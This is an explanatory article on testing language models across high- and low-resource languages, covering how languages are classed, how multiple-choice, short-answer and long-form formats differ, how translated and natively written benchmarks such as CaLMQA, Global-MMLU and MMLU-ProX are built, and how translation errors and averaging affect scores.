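# Testing language models across high- and low-resource languages: benchmark design, surface checks and averaging

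## What is measured when a language model is tested in many languages?

Multilingual evaluation means asking a language model questions in many languages and scoring its answers separately for each language. Developers use the scores to see which languages a model handles badly, and researchers use them to compare models. Some question sets, or benchmarks, are multiple-choice, and others require several paragraphs of prose. Some cover half a dozen languages, while *MultiWikiQA* (2025) covers more than 300. Nearly all benchmarks produce a percentage score, but the same percentage can reflect rather different abilities.

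A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next token is, picking one and adding it to the passage. A token is a common word, a fragment of a word or a single character. The model gets its abilities from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. Further training then adapts it to answer questions. A model has little chance to learn a language that hardly appears in its training text.

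Most languages hardly appear in online text. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two national languages, one with around 29 million native speakers and the other with 18 million. The larger one had 2 million Wikipedia articles and the smaller one 5,500, a ratio of more than 360 to one. The amount of text in a language depends on how many speakers it has, how many of them write online, and whether companies and governments have paid for dictionaries, archives and datasets.

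The imbalance also affects tokens, because developers choose a model's tokens largely by what is frequent in the text they have. A word in a language that is rare in that text therefore tends to be split into more tokens. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), a statistical study of why scores differ between languages, cites earlier measurements in which the number of tokens per word varied by orders of magnitude. If an evaluator limits answer length in tokens, answers have room for fewer words in some languages than in others.

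### Two definitions of a low-resource language

A language is high-resource if it has a lot of digital text and software tools, and low-resource if it has very little of either. There is no agreed cut-off, so each study has to state its own.

Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled data each has. They measured unlabelled data, which is plain text, by counting Wikipedia pages. Labelled data is text with the right answers added by people so that a program can learn a task from it, and they measured this by counting the datasets in two large catalogues. They ignored the size of each dataset because tasks differ too much in how much data they need. A translation system needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system could work with about 100,000.

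| Class | Data available in 2020 | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled datasets | 222 | 1.0 billion | Fijian, Cherokee |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Plenty of text, too few labelled datasets | 28 | 1.1 billion | Hebrew, Indonesian |
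| 4 | As much text as class 5, fewer labelled datasets | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Hungarian |
| 5 | Abundant text and labelled datasets | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

*CaLMQA*, the benchmark that will be the running example, uses a much simpler rule. Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) published 51,700 questions in 23 languages; their 2024 preprint had about 2,600, also in 23 languages. In the preprint, a language counted as low-resource if Google Translate did not support it or if it had no Wikipedia of its own. Twelve languages were low-resource by this rule, including Fijian, Kirundi, Afar, Wolof and Tswana. The other eleven, from English and Chinese to Hebrew and Hungarian, formed a single "high- and mid-resource" group.

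The two definitions agree on many languages, such as Fijian, which is near the bottom of both. Neither definition is a measure of population, as Hungarian and Kirundi show. The preprint gives Hungarian 13 million speakers and Kirundi, the language of Burundi, 12 to 13 million, yet puts them in opposite groups.

Hebrew's classification is less clear because it depends on how a study groups languages. CaLMQA groups it with English. The 2020 classes place it two steps below English because it has few labelled datasets, so a study that drew its line between classes 3 and 4 would report Hebrew as low-resource.

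A language can also change category because a company updates a product. B2B News' *Google Translate adds support for 110 new languages* (2024) dates the announcement of one such update to 27 June 2024 and lists Fijian and Afar among the additions; Google's own announcement also names Wolof. By October, Keerthana (2024), in *Launching New African Languages*, a notice to the Translate user community, was listing Tswana and Rundi (another name for Kirundi) among the languages gaining dictation. For Fijian the consequence is easy to work out. It must have had at least some Wikipedia pages, or it would not be in class 1. Once Translate supported it as well, neither half of the CaLMQA rule applied, and a researcher using the rule to the letter would have had to move Fijian out of the low-resource group, although the amount of Fijian text in the world was about what it had been the week before.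 (The 2025 version still describes Fijian and Kirundi as under-resourced, which seems the sensible choice.)

The 2020 classes are also becoming outdated, though more slowly, because they predate the current kind of model and Wikipedia is now only a small part of what developers train on. They still track results surprisingly well. Uppadhyay and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. The average score was 42.1% for languages in class 1, 47.2% in class 2, 53.3% in class 3, 60.4% in class 4 and 69.6% in class 5. Not every benchmark covers every language, so raw averages could mislead if languages in the lower classes were in the harder tests. The researchers therefore also put the scores on a common scale within each benchmark, and the averages still rose from each class to the next. They have no figure for class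 0, which holds 88% of the languages that Joshi and colleagues classified.

### What each question format demands

CaLMQA covers 23 languages, including Kirundi. One of its Kirundi questions is "Kuber iki umwami wa mbere w'uburundi yitwa Ntare?" ("Why was the first king of Burundi called Ntare (Lion)?"). Arora and colleagues call a question like this culturally specific, meaning that it refers to something unique to one or a few cultures, or that its answer depends on the cultural or regional context. A test could cover the same subject in any of the three usual formats, and the format changes what a model must be able to do.

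As a multiple-choice item, the question would come with, say, four possible reasons for the name, and the model would have to pick one without writing any Kirundi. Often the evaluation software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, so the model does not even produce a letter. The quality of such an item depends heavily on its wrong options, since a model can often eliminate silly ones without knowing anything about Burundi. MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, the university's account of a question set in 16 African languages, describes three plausible wrong answers for each question, included to prevent this.

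Guessing also lifts multiple-choice scores. With four options, a model that understands nothing gets about 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

If a model guesses at random on the four-option questions it cannot answer, a score of 42% means that it can answer about 23% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 70% means that it can answer 60%. The ratio between the two scores is five to three, but the ratio without guessing is closer to five to two. This is an illustration and not a correction to apply to published scores, because real benchmarks do not all have four options and models seldom guess completely at random. But it suggests that multiple-choice results overstate a model's ability most in the languages where it is weakest.

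A short-answer version might ask what the name Ntare means, with "lion" as the expected answer. Guessing is nearly useless here, but the model still has to write only a word or a phrase, and in many tests it can copy that from a text it is given. *MultiWikiQA* uses a common reading comprehension design, in which each item has a passage, a question and an answer taken word for word from the passage. A model can do well by finding the right place in the passage, without knowing the subject beforehand or being able to compose a sentence.

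CaLMQA's version of the question requires a long free-text answer. The instructions to question writers in the 2024 preprint set the minimum at three or four sentences. The model must choose the Kirundi words, get the grammar right, keep to the language throughout and stop when it has finished. It has no options to eliminate and no passage to copy from. Free-text answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice tests, which software can mark in seconds, because two good answers may have hardly a word in common.

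That cost affects which abilities are tested. In 13 of the 15 benchmarks behind the averages by class above, the model selects an answer by probability. Only two require it to generate text, and those are mathematics problems where the software looks for the right number. Uppadhyay and colleagues also ran some translation and summarisation tests, but these covered just 12 languages of India, too few for their main analysis. The rise from 42.1% to 69.6% therefore mostly reflects how well the models recognise answers, and doesn't show how well they write in class 1 languages.

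### Understanding, knowing and writing

To answer the Ntare question properly, a model has to interpret the Kirundi sentence as a request for the reason behind a king's name, recall that reason or the traditional explanation, and write the answer in Kirundi. A model can have some of these abilities without the others, and the kind of error depends on which one is missing. A model that misreads the question might describe the animal, or a different king. A model that reads it correctly but lacks the history might invent a legend in good Kirundi. A model that reads it correctly and has the history might give the right explanation in English.

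The 2024 preprint has an example of the last kind of gap. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released that year, would often name the language of the question (for example, "I see you're speaking in Balochi!") and then continue in English. The model had evidently identified the language, but it is harder to tell whether it had also understood the question, since some of its replies were requests for the user to rephrase or translate.

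An evaluator can separate the abilities to some extent by asking the same question in more than one way. The question set that MBZUAI describes pairs each local language with English. For example, it might show a photograph of a traditional dish and ask in both Oromo and English what the dish is called. If a model answers correctly in English but not in Oromo, it can identify the dish, and the problem is with its Oromo. A multiple-choice version in Oromo helps narrow down the problem. A model that reliably picks the right option but cannot give the answer in its own words probably has trouble writing Oromo rather than reading it. If it fails every version, including the English one, it most likely lacks the knowledge needed to answer.

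*Afri-MCQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images from African cultures, includes control tests that measure language ability separately from cultural knowledge. Models scored close to zero on its open-ended questions when the question came in the native language or as speech. That result alone could mean that the models know little about African cultures, or that they cannot handle the languages. On the control tests, the models also did markedly worse in the native languages than in English, so at least part of the failure is due to language. The near-zero scores should not be carried over to text-only tests like CaLMQA, because a model can also get a question about an image wrong by misjudging what the image shows.

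Tests can never fully separate a model's factual knowledge from its ability in a language. A model may have been trained on a fact in only one language and be unable to produce it in another, so there is no single answer to whether it has that knowledge. Some questions also lose part of their meaning in English, so failure on the English version is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

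### One question from start to finish

Suppose that an evaluator wants one overall figure for a model on a test in 23 languages. The Ntare question, which a native speaker wrote in Kirundi, goes through these steps:

1. **Asking.** The evaluator sends the Kirundi sentence to the model and stores the reply.
2. **Surface check.** Software tests whether the reply is in Kirundi, free of runaway repetition and neither empty nor an error message.
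3. **Correctness.** A person who knows the subject, or a second language model acting as a judge, decides whether the explanation of the king's name is right.
4. **Kirundi score.** The evaluator computes the share of the Kirundi questions that the model answered acceptably.
5. **Macro-average.** The evaluator takes the mean of the 23 language scores, with every language counting equally.

A model that gives the right reason in faultless English fails at step 2, and one that gives an invented reason in faultless Kirundi fails at step 3. Both failures lower the Kirundi score by the same amount, so a reader who sees only that score cannot tell whether the model lacks the language or the history.

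The macro-average, an unweighted mean of the scores for each language, is usually the main result reported. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe the dominant format as a table of scores by language plus this mean. With 100 questions in Kirundi, the answer about Ntare counts for one percentage point of the Kirundi score and about 0.04 points of the macro-average.

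## What happens to a benchmark when its questions are translated?

Most multilingual benchmarks start out in English. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 public benchmarks for generated text and found only four with material collected directly in the languages tested. The other 17 involve translation, usually from English.

Translation is popular mainly because it is cheap. For *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) produced 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages for about $80,000, or roughly 25 cents per question per language. The $80,000 also covers the cost of running models on the questions. Writing the questions from scratch would require people in every language who know the subjects, write well and have the time.

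Translation also makes scores easier to compare. A parallel benchmark has the same questions in every language, so if a model scores 80% in French and 57% in Yoruba, harder subjects in Yoruba cannot explain the gap. But the Yoruba translation could be worse, and the model would then lose marks for the translator's mistakes.

### Building a translated benchmark

*MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2021) consists of questions that people had typed into Google in English, with short answers such as a name, a date or a number. *Belebele* (Bandarkar and colleagues, 2024) is a reading test in which each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Its 122 "language variants" include some languages twice, in different scripts. Two other large benchmarks are based on MMLU, an English collection of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025)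 is a translation of MMLU itself, while Xuan and colleagues translated MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options.

| Benchmark | Languages | Questions per language | Answer format | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA | 26 | 10,000 | Short answer | People |
| Belebele | 122 variants | 900 | Four options | People |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | About 14,000 | Four options | Professionals, volunteers and Google Translate |
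| MMLU-ProX | 29 | 11,829 | Up to ten options | Claude Sonnet 3.7, with checks by other models and by people |

Global-MMLU's translation method varies by language. Singh and colleagues ran MMLU through Google Translate into 41 languages, then improved some of the translations. For ten languages they used professional translations that OpenAI had released, and for Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish they paid professionals to correct the machine output. Volunteers worked on another eleven, including Amharic, Sinhala and Telugu. The remaining 16 are unedited Google Translate output. A language counted as "crowdsourced" with as few as 50 human-translated questions, so more than 99% of its questions could be machine-translated.

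Xuan and colleagues object that a mixture like this creates differences in quality that are hard to measure, so they followed one procedure throughout:

1. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from Anthropic, translated each question.
2. The same model reviewed its translation against the English and revised it.
3. A model from another company looked for serious discrepancies, which people then dealt with. OpenAI's o3 did this for Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, and GPT-4.1 for the other languages.
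4. In 15 of the languages, two professional translators rated a sample of 280 questions from 1 to 5.

Accuracy ratings averaged 4.90 in Korean and 4.68 in French, but 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. Only the law questions in Yoruba did badly enough for the team to translate them again.

The main result of MMLU-ProX is that models do much worse in low-resource languages, "with gaps of up to 24.3%". That number matches the difference between 81.3% in French and 57.0% in Yoruba for DeepSeek-R1, the model with the highest average. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode had a larger gap of 44 points, between 80.9% in Italian and 36.9% in Wolof. Translators rated the Yoruba and Wolof versions lowest, so translation errors may explain part of these gaps. They probably don't explain most of the difference, if they lower scores about as much in these languages as in European ones.

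### What translation errors cost

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied English benchmarks that the commercial translator DeepL had translated into 20 European Union languages. A single mistranslated word ruined some questions. In a Slovenian maths problem, feet became metres, which invalidated the calculation. A Danish science question about stopping distance became one about stopping time. In a French ethics question, "Wrong" became "Faux" (false), which turned a moral judgement into a factual one.

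Not every odd sentence is the translator's fault. One English science question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "planets", and the German version faithfully has plants as well. The researchers therefore recorded problems in the English originals separately. They had four language models mark the errors in the translations, and used the marks in a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how several factors affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

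*P*(correct) = σ(*aT* + *bS* + *cE* + *D*)

Here *T* is 1 if the translation has at least one marked error and 0 otherwise, *S* is 1 if the English original has a problem, and *E* is 1 if the same model answered the English original correctly. *D* adjusts for the language, the dataset and the model being tested. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The coefficient of interest is *a*, which the researchers converted into percentage points by averaging the change in probability when *T* goes from 0 to 1.

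A translation error was associated with a drop of 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, depending on which model marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model could answer in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. When GPT-5.2 marked the errors, 63% of the translated observations involved an error and the average drop was 6.76 points, so errors lowered the overall score by about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.76).

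This is a correlation, and the estimated drop could be too large or too small. Long or convoluted questions are probably harder both to translate and to answer in a foreign language, which would inflate the estimate, and controlling for the English answer removes only part of this effect. The error marks are also unreliable. GPT-5.2 agreed best with professional translators but scored only 0.55, where 1 means that both marked the same stretches of text. Random mistakes in the marks would tend to make the estimate too small.

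Thellmann and colleagues also predicted how each model would have scored without any translation errors, and the order of the models hardly changed. They take this to mean that errors lower every model's score by about the same amount. But their equation uses a single coefficient *a* for all eight models, so it cannot represent a model whose score is less affected by bad translations than the others. The stable ranking therefore partly results from how they set up the calculation.

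Cruder translation can do more damage. MLAMA, a set of factual statements in 53 languages, was made by translating sentence patterns and names separately. Each language has one version of "[X] was born in [Y]", and software inserts the names. In Russian the verb has to agree with the person's gender, but the pattern's verb is masculine, which is wrong for women such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. Some patterns are also mistranslated. The Czech one for "the capital of" uses *kapitál*, which means financial capital.

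Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, compared these patterned sentences with translations of whole sentences. They made one set of translations with Google Translate and, for the Slavic languages, a second set with GPT-4o-mini, which they instructed to keep the names that MLAMA uses. They tested one model, Llama-2-7b, and counted a fact as known if the model gave the right ending a higher probability than any of up to 50 wrong ones.

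| Language | Patterned sentences | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | – |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | – |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | – |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | – |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |

(The facts differ from language to language, so only comparisons along a row are valid.)

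Better grammar does not account for all of the gains. Google Translate sometimes added a clarification, for example that a title belongs to a film, which gave the model a hint that the original lacked. GPT-4o-mini had less freedom to add such hints, and its gains were about half as large in Russian and less than half as large in Czech, with almost no gain in Ukrainian and a loss in Croatian. In Vietnamese and in Indonesian, which gained 24 points, words change form very little, and most of the improvement came from better wording of the patterns. When the correct Czech phrase replaced the erroneous *kapitál*, the share of capitals that the model could name, given the country, rose from 52% to 89%.

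### Machine translation against human translation

Whole-sentence machine translation is now the normal practice, and several groups have compared it with human translation. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) used four tests of inference, paraphrase and common sense that professionals had already translated into 7 to 15 languages. It translated the same tests with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, and compared how three rather old models (XLM-R, BLOOMz and AYA-101) scored on the two versions.

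According to the paper's introduction, the two versions differed by less than 1.5 points on average, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. (Spearman's measure compares the order of two lists and equals 1 when the order is identical.) The body of the paper gives an average difference of about 2.6 points, and the ten Spearman correlations in its results average 0.87. These less favourable figures are probably safer to use. In either case, the correlation measures whether a model's best and worst *languages* stay the same, not whether a machine-translated test would put the *models* in the right order.

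Some large differences also partly cancel out in the average. On a test of completing short stories, AYA-101 fell from 94% to 86% in Burmese and from 90% to 82% in Russian when machine translation replaced human translation. On a two-option test of cause and effect, XLM-R rose from 49% to 59% in Quechua. Guessing would score 50% on that test, so the model apparently understood some of the machine-translated Quechua but none of the human translation. Removing questions in which another language model found more than two major translation errors narrowed AYA-101's gap in only 12 of 35 comparisons. It widened the gap in four and made no difference in the rest, many of which had almost no gap to begin with.

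Rajaee and colleagues also used their 198 languages to check whether the few low-resource languages in existing benchmarks are typical, and found that they mostly are not. On the cause-and-effect test, BLOOMz averaged 63.0% in the original benchmark's low-resource languages but 54.3% in the larger set of low-resource languages. Existing benchmarks overstate performance in low-resource languages by up to 4 points according to the paper's introduction and up to 8.7 according to its conclusion, but its results include a gap of 14.9 points for BLOOMz on the story test. AYA-101 scored slightly higher in the larger set on two of the three tests. The comparison cannot rule out that bad translation caused part of the apparent drop, because NLLB translates less well into low-resource languages and may do especially badly in the ones that benchmark creators left out.

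Newer models seem to have less trouble with machine translation, at least in well-supported languages. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) used 25 multiple-choice questions from PISA, the international programme that tests 15-year-olds in reading and mathematics. PISA questions are a good choice because the organisers take unusual care to check that the language versions are equivalent. They compared the official translations in 43 languages with Google Translate versions, asking each question five times at each of five settings. Claude models scored 92.3% on the official translations and 92.8% on the Google Translate versions, and GPT-5.1 scored 89.5% and 90.1%.

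Scores that close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to appear. The nine hardest questions leave more, and scores there were also no lower with the machine versions, at 80.5% against 80.0% for Claude and 76.7% against 75.6% for GPT-5.1. The more serious limits are that there are only 25 questions and that they are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them and could recognise even a poor translation. The 43 languages also include none from sub-Saharan Africa.

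For one such language, Yoruba, Singh and colleagues found an unexpected result when they compared human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive part of MMLU. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did significantly better on the machine version, whereas in French, models generally did better on the human version. The researchers suggest that these models learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text, so they know that kind best. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well the models cope with the Yoruba that people write, whereas the usual worry is that translation errors lower scores.

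### A wider lead on translated prompts

All of these tests have a fixed right answer. Kreutzer and colleagues looked at a test without one, in which GPT-4o chose the better of two replies to the same prompt, one from Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and the other from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They took 250 prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and translated each into another language and back again. This kept the language and subject the same and added only the traces of translation.

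On the original prompts, Aya Expanse led by 0.18, where the lead is its share of wins minus its share of losses. Without ties, this would mean winning 59% of the comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues report that translation increased the lead to 0.32, or 66% of comparisons. However, they used four translation systems, and their own breakdown gives quite different increases:

| Translation system | Quality score of the translated prompts | Increase in Aya Expanse 8B's lead |
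|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.65 | 0.02 |
| Command A | 92.80 | 0.05 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.57 | 0.14 |
| NLLB | 90.03 | 0.06 |

The lead rose from 0.18 to 0.32 only when Aya Expanse 32B translated the prompts. With Google Translate, it would have been about 0.20. Translation quality clearly matters, but it cannot explain the whole difference, since NLLB's translations scored slightly worse than Aya Expanse 32B's and had less than half the effect. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Aya Expanse 8B handles translated prompts well because its training data included many of them. Aya Expanse 32B, which had by far the largest effect, is also a bigger model from the same family, so it may have rewritten the prompts in a style that the 8B model handles easily, although the experiment did not test this.

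A round trip puts the text through the translation system twice, so the effect on a normal translated benchmark, which goes through once, might well be smaller.

### Why the results differ

These studies measured different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often pick the right option despite a clumsy sentence, but it fails when a translation error affects a word the answer depends on, like the feet and metres in the Slovenian problem. With an open prompt, almost any change in wording can alter the length, tone or content of the reply, and the judge evaluates the whole reply.

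Accuracy and preference also respond to different problems. If bad translation lowers every model's accuracy by 4 points, a contest between two models is unaffected because both had the same bad prompts. The contest changes when one model handles the prompts better than the other, and then even a slight advantage can change the outcome of many close decisions. So the 4.3 points of Thellmann and colleagues and the wider lead in the round-trip experiment are compatible, but neither should be converted into the other.

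Translation quality explains much of the rest. The large losses in Semenov and Sennrich's results come from sentence patterns that no competent translator would produce, while Google Translate did little or no harm in the round-trip experiment and on the PISA questions. The models also differ. All the models that Rajaee and colleagues tested are older than GPT-5.1, with XLM-R and BLOOMz older by several years, and a stronger model is presumably better at guessing what a garbled question was supposed to mean.

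Machine translation can reasonably be expected to shift the score on a multiple-choice test by a few points at most in a language that Google Translate handles well. There is hardly any basis for an estimate for languages such as Kirundi and Afar, because direct comparisons need a good human translation, and those are rarest in the languages where machine translation is weakest. Quechua, Haitian Creole and Yoruba are about the lowest-resource languages for which there is evidence, and the results for Quechua and Yoruba are among the strangest.

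### What better translation cannot fix

One MMLU question is about voting behaviour in the United States. A model needs knowledge of the country as well as Swahili to answer even a flawless Swahili translation of it.

Singh and colleagues measured how common such questions are by having 200 people review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people reviewed each question and noted whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. If at least half agreed on one of these, the question counted as culturally sensitive, a label close to what Arora and colleagues call culturally specific. The rest counted as culturally agnostic. In total, 792 questions (28%) counted as culturally sensitive. Among these, 86.5% of the culture labels were for Western culture, and 84.9% of the region labels were for North America or Europe. The annotators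 labelled the English questions, and their labels carry over to the other 41 languages.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on each part and compared those rankings with the ranking on all 2,850 questions. On average across languages, the models moved by a total of 7.3 places on the culturally sensitive questions, or about half a place per model, and 3.7 places on the agnostic ones, or about a quarter of a place per model.

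Culture may not explain all of the difference between 7.3 and 3.7. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The two parts also cover different subjects. Humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the agnostic ones, while science, technology and mathematics account for 3% and 45%. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at history would rank differently on the two parts even if culture had no effect. The subject mix seems to affect the scores as well. The models did better on the culturally sensitive questions in the full benchmark, but worse on them in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind and a more even mix of subjects.

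The labels are still useful, because an evaluator can report the two parts separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend, and use the culturally agnostic part to compare languages. But the labels only sort MMLU's existing questions, and Global-MMLU adds no new culturally specific ones. A Kirundi edition would have many questions about American law and history and almost certainly none about King Ntare.

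## How are questions written natively in each language?

A native benchmark consists of questions that people wrote or collected separately in each language, without translation. For CaLMQA, paid Kirundi speakers wrote questions about their own region, including one about King Ntare.

Native material is more common than Kreutzer and colleagues' survey suggests, at least for simpler tasks. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 presenting tests with non-English content, and found that 61.4% used original material in the language. The most common task was sorting texts into categories, and the most common source was news. Labelling existing newspaper articles is much easier than writing hundreds of good questions.

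### Forum questions in eleven languages

For the eleven high- and mid-resource languages in the 2024 preprint, Arora and colleagues took questions from websites where people ask strangers for information, such as Zhihu in Chinese and Gutefrage in German. They paid $510 for 51 suggestions of websites with at least 500 good, answered questions on a range of topics. Four of the suggested sites were usable, and the researchers found the other nine themselves.

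Most of the people who then chose the questions were native speakers from Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks. They had to read the guidelines, pass a test and complete a trial batch of five questions. A suitable question needed a long answer, was specific to the culture, was something a native speaker would ask, had an objective answer and made sense without pictures or links. A researcher reviewed every question and answer, and the workers had to clarify or replace the unsuitable ones. This produced 923 questions with answers for $1,427, about $1.55 each.

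Forum questions are valuable because they come from people who wanted to know the answer, so they can cover topics a benchmark designer would be unlikely to think of. For example, one Hungarian user asked how to mix the right colour for helmets from the era of Miklós Horthy, regent of Hungary from 1920 to 1944.

### Hired writers in twelve languages

The other twelve languages have too little online text for this method. They are Afar, Balochi, Faroese, Fijian, Hiligaynon, Kirundi, Papiamento, Pashto, Samoan, Tongan, Tswana and Wolof. Arora and colleagues hired 29 native speakers on the freelancing site Upwork, one to three per language. Each completed a paid comprehension test and then wrote up to 25 questions, with English translations, for 65 cents to a dollar per question. The 548 questions cost $833 in total.

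These questions cost about $1.52 each, almost the same as the forum questions, but the forum questions came with answers. The researchers could afford written answers in only one of the twelve languages, Kirundi, where they paid $2 each for 53 answers. In the other eleven, graders have no reference answer to compare with a model's answer.

At least one researcher also reviewed each of these questions, presumably in English translation. This would catch questions that were too vague or too easy, but not clumsy or misspelt Afar. For languages with a single question writer, a second speaker may never have read the questions.

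People who have to invent 25 questions about their own culture also tend to choose different subjects from people who need information. In ten of the twelve languages, the largest category was religion, beliefs, customs and traditions. The preprint attributes this to how the researchers collected the questions, which seems right, since Samoan speakers, for example, presumably also have practical questions about tax and car repairs.

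### Fifty-one translated questions as a control

Arora and colleagues added 51 culturally agnostic questions to help separate a model's local knowledge from its ability in the language. They took these from an English-language Reddit forum for simple explanations, choosing questions that were fairly short and answerable without jargon. Paid speakers translated them into Balochi, Fijian and Kirundi for $30 per language, and GPT-4 Turbo translated them into the other 19 languages. A model that answers these questions well in Fijian but fails on the ones about Fiji probably lacks the local knowledge.

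The control is far from perfect, because the agnostic questions are more often about science and health, so the two sets differ in subject as well as in culture. The machine translations are a bigger problem in some languages. GPT-4 Turbo translated the questions into Afar, but none of the seven models tested in the preprint, including GPT-4 Turbo, could reliably write Afar. A bad answer to an agnostic question in Afar may therefore be a reasonable response to a garbled question.

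### How uneven the 2024 version is

Spanish has 102 culturally specific questions, while Tongan and Papiamento have 10 each. In the low-resource languages, the number depended largely on how many writers the researchers could find. Fijian and Pashto each have 75, the equivalent of three writers contributing 25 questions each. With 10 questions, a single answer changes the Tongan score by ten percentage points.

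The questions also differ a lot in length, averaging 254 bytes in the forum languages and 75 bytes in the others. Byte counts aren't directly comparable across scripts, because an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter takes two, and a Hindi or Japanese character usually takes three. The 51 control questions have the same content in every language, so the last column below adjusts for this by dividing the average length of the culturally specific questions by that of the control questions.

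| Language | Source | Questions | Average length (bytes) | Control questions (bytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Forum | 102 | 430 | 84 | 5.1 |
| Japanese | Forum | 75 | 512 | 104 | 4.9 |
| German | Forum | 96 | 305 | 82 | 3.7 |
| Hebrew | Forum | 96 | 143 | 93 | 1.5 |
| Arabic | Forum | 85 | 74 | 109 | 0.7 |
| Hindi | Forum | 91 | 122 | 184 | 0.7 |
| Balochi | Hired writers | 65 | 123 | 96 | 1.3 |
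| Fijian | Hired writers | 75 | 75 | 93 | 0.8 |
| Tongan | Hired writers | 10 | 81 | 102 | 0.8 |
| Kirundi | Hired writers | 53 | 65 | 88 | 0.7 |
| Wolof | Hired writers | 50 | 45 | 78 | 0.6 |

Arora and colleagues attribute the difference in length to forum users describing their situation before they ask, whereas nobody told the hired writers to add context. This explanation fits Spanish, Japanese and German well, but not Arabic and Hindi, whose forum questions are about as short as those from hired writers. The extra context could help a model by giving it clues or hurt it by making the question harder to find, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Either way, answering a Spanish question in this benchmark is a rather different task from answering a Wolof one.

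### What changed in 2025

The July 2025 version has 51,700 culturally specific questions, about 35 times the preprint's 1,471, in the same number of languages. Arora and colleagues still hired native speakers for under-resourced languages, but for high-resource languages they describe crawling forums, which means using software to collect questions in bulk. Crawled questions presumably account for nearly all of the growth. If so, the imbalance between languages is now much larger than 102 to 10.

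The 2024 definition of "culturally specific" covered questions that people from the cultures associated with a language were more likely than other people to ask. The revised 2025 definition instead requires a question to have a culturally unique subject or an answer that varies by culture or region.

The new definition is stricter in at least some cases. The preprint gives "Why is the game development industry laying off so many people?" as an example of a culturally specific English question. English speakers may ask this more often than others, although that would be hard to check. Under the 2025 definition, the question would count only if the right answer were different in, say, Japan. The questions about King Ntare and the Hungarian helmets meet both definitions. Results for "culturally specific questions" therefore cannot be compared directly between the two versions.

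### Questions from Wikipedia and from search queries

A more uniform method is to give writers in every language the same kind of source text and the same quota. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, did this for 31 languages, with 500 questions in each:

1. They took the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language from 2016 to 2021 and cut out passages of about 3,000 characters.
2. Annotators rated how local each topic was, from 1 (a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (YouTube). The researchers dropped everything above 3.
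3. Native speakers wrote difficult questions about the passages, each with a single short answer.
4. Reviewers from a different company checked the questions. Two more people then tried to answer each one, and the researchers discarded it if either thought the original answer was wrong or found the question ambiguous.
5. Translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English. The researchers also made a machine-translated copy of everything.

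This is much more checking than CaLMQA's questions received. However, people who write questions with the answer in front of them ask different questions from people who need the answer. In a post about TyDi QA, an earlier native benchmark, Google Research (2020) warned that writers who can see the answer tend to reuse words from the passage containing it, so a model can learn to find the answer by matching words. Google therefore collected TyDi QA's questions from people who did not yet know the answer. Models taking the MultiLoKo test never see the passage, so they can't use word matching. But its questions are still quiz questions, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can help with what Swedes or Bengalis want to know.

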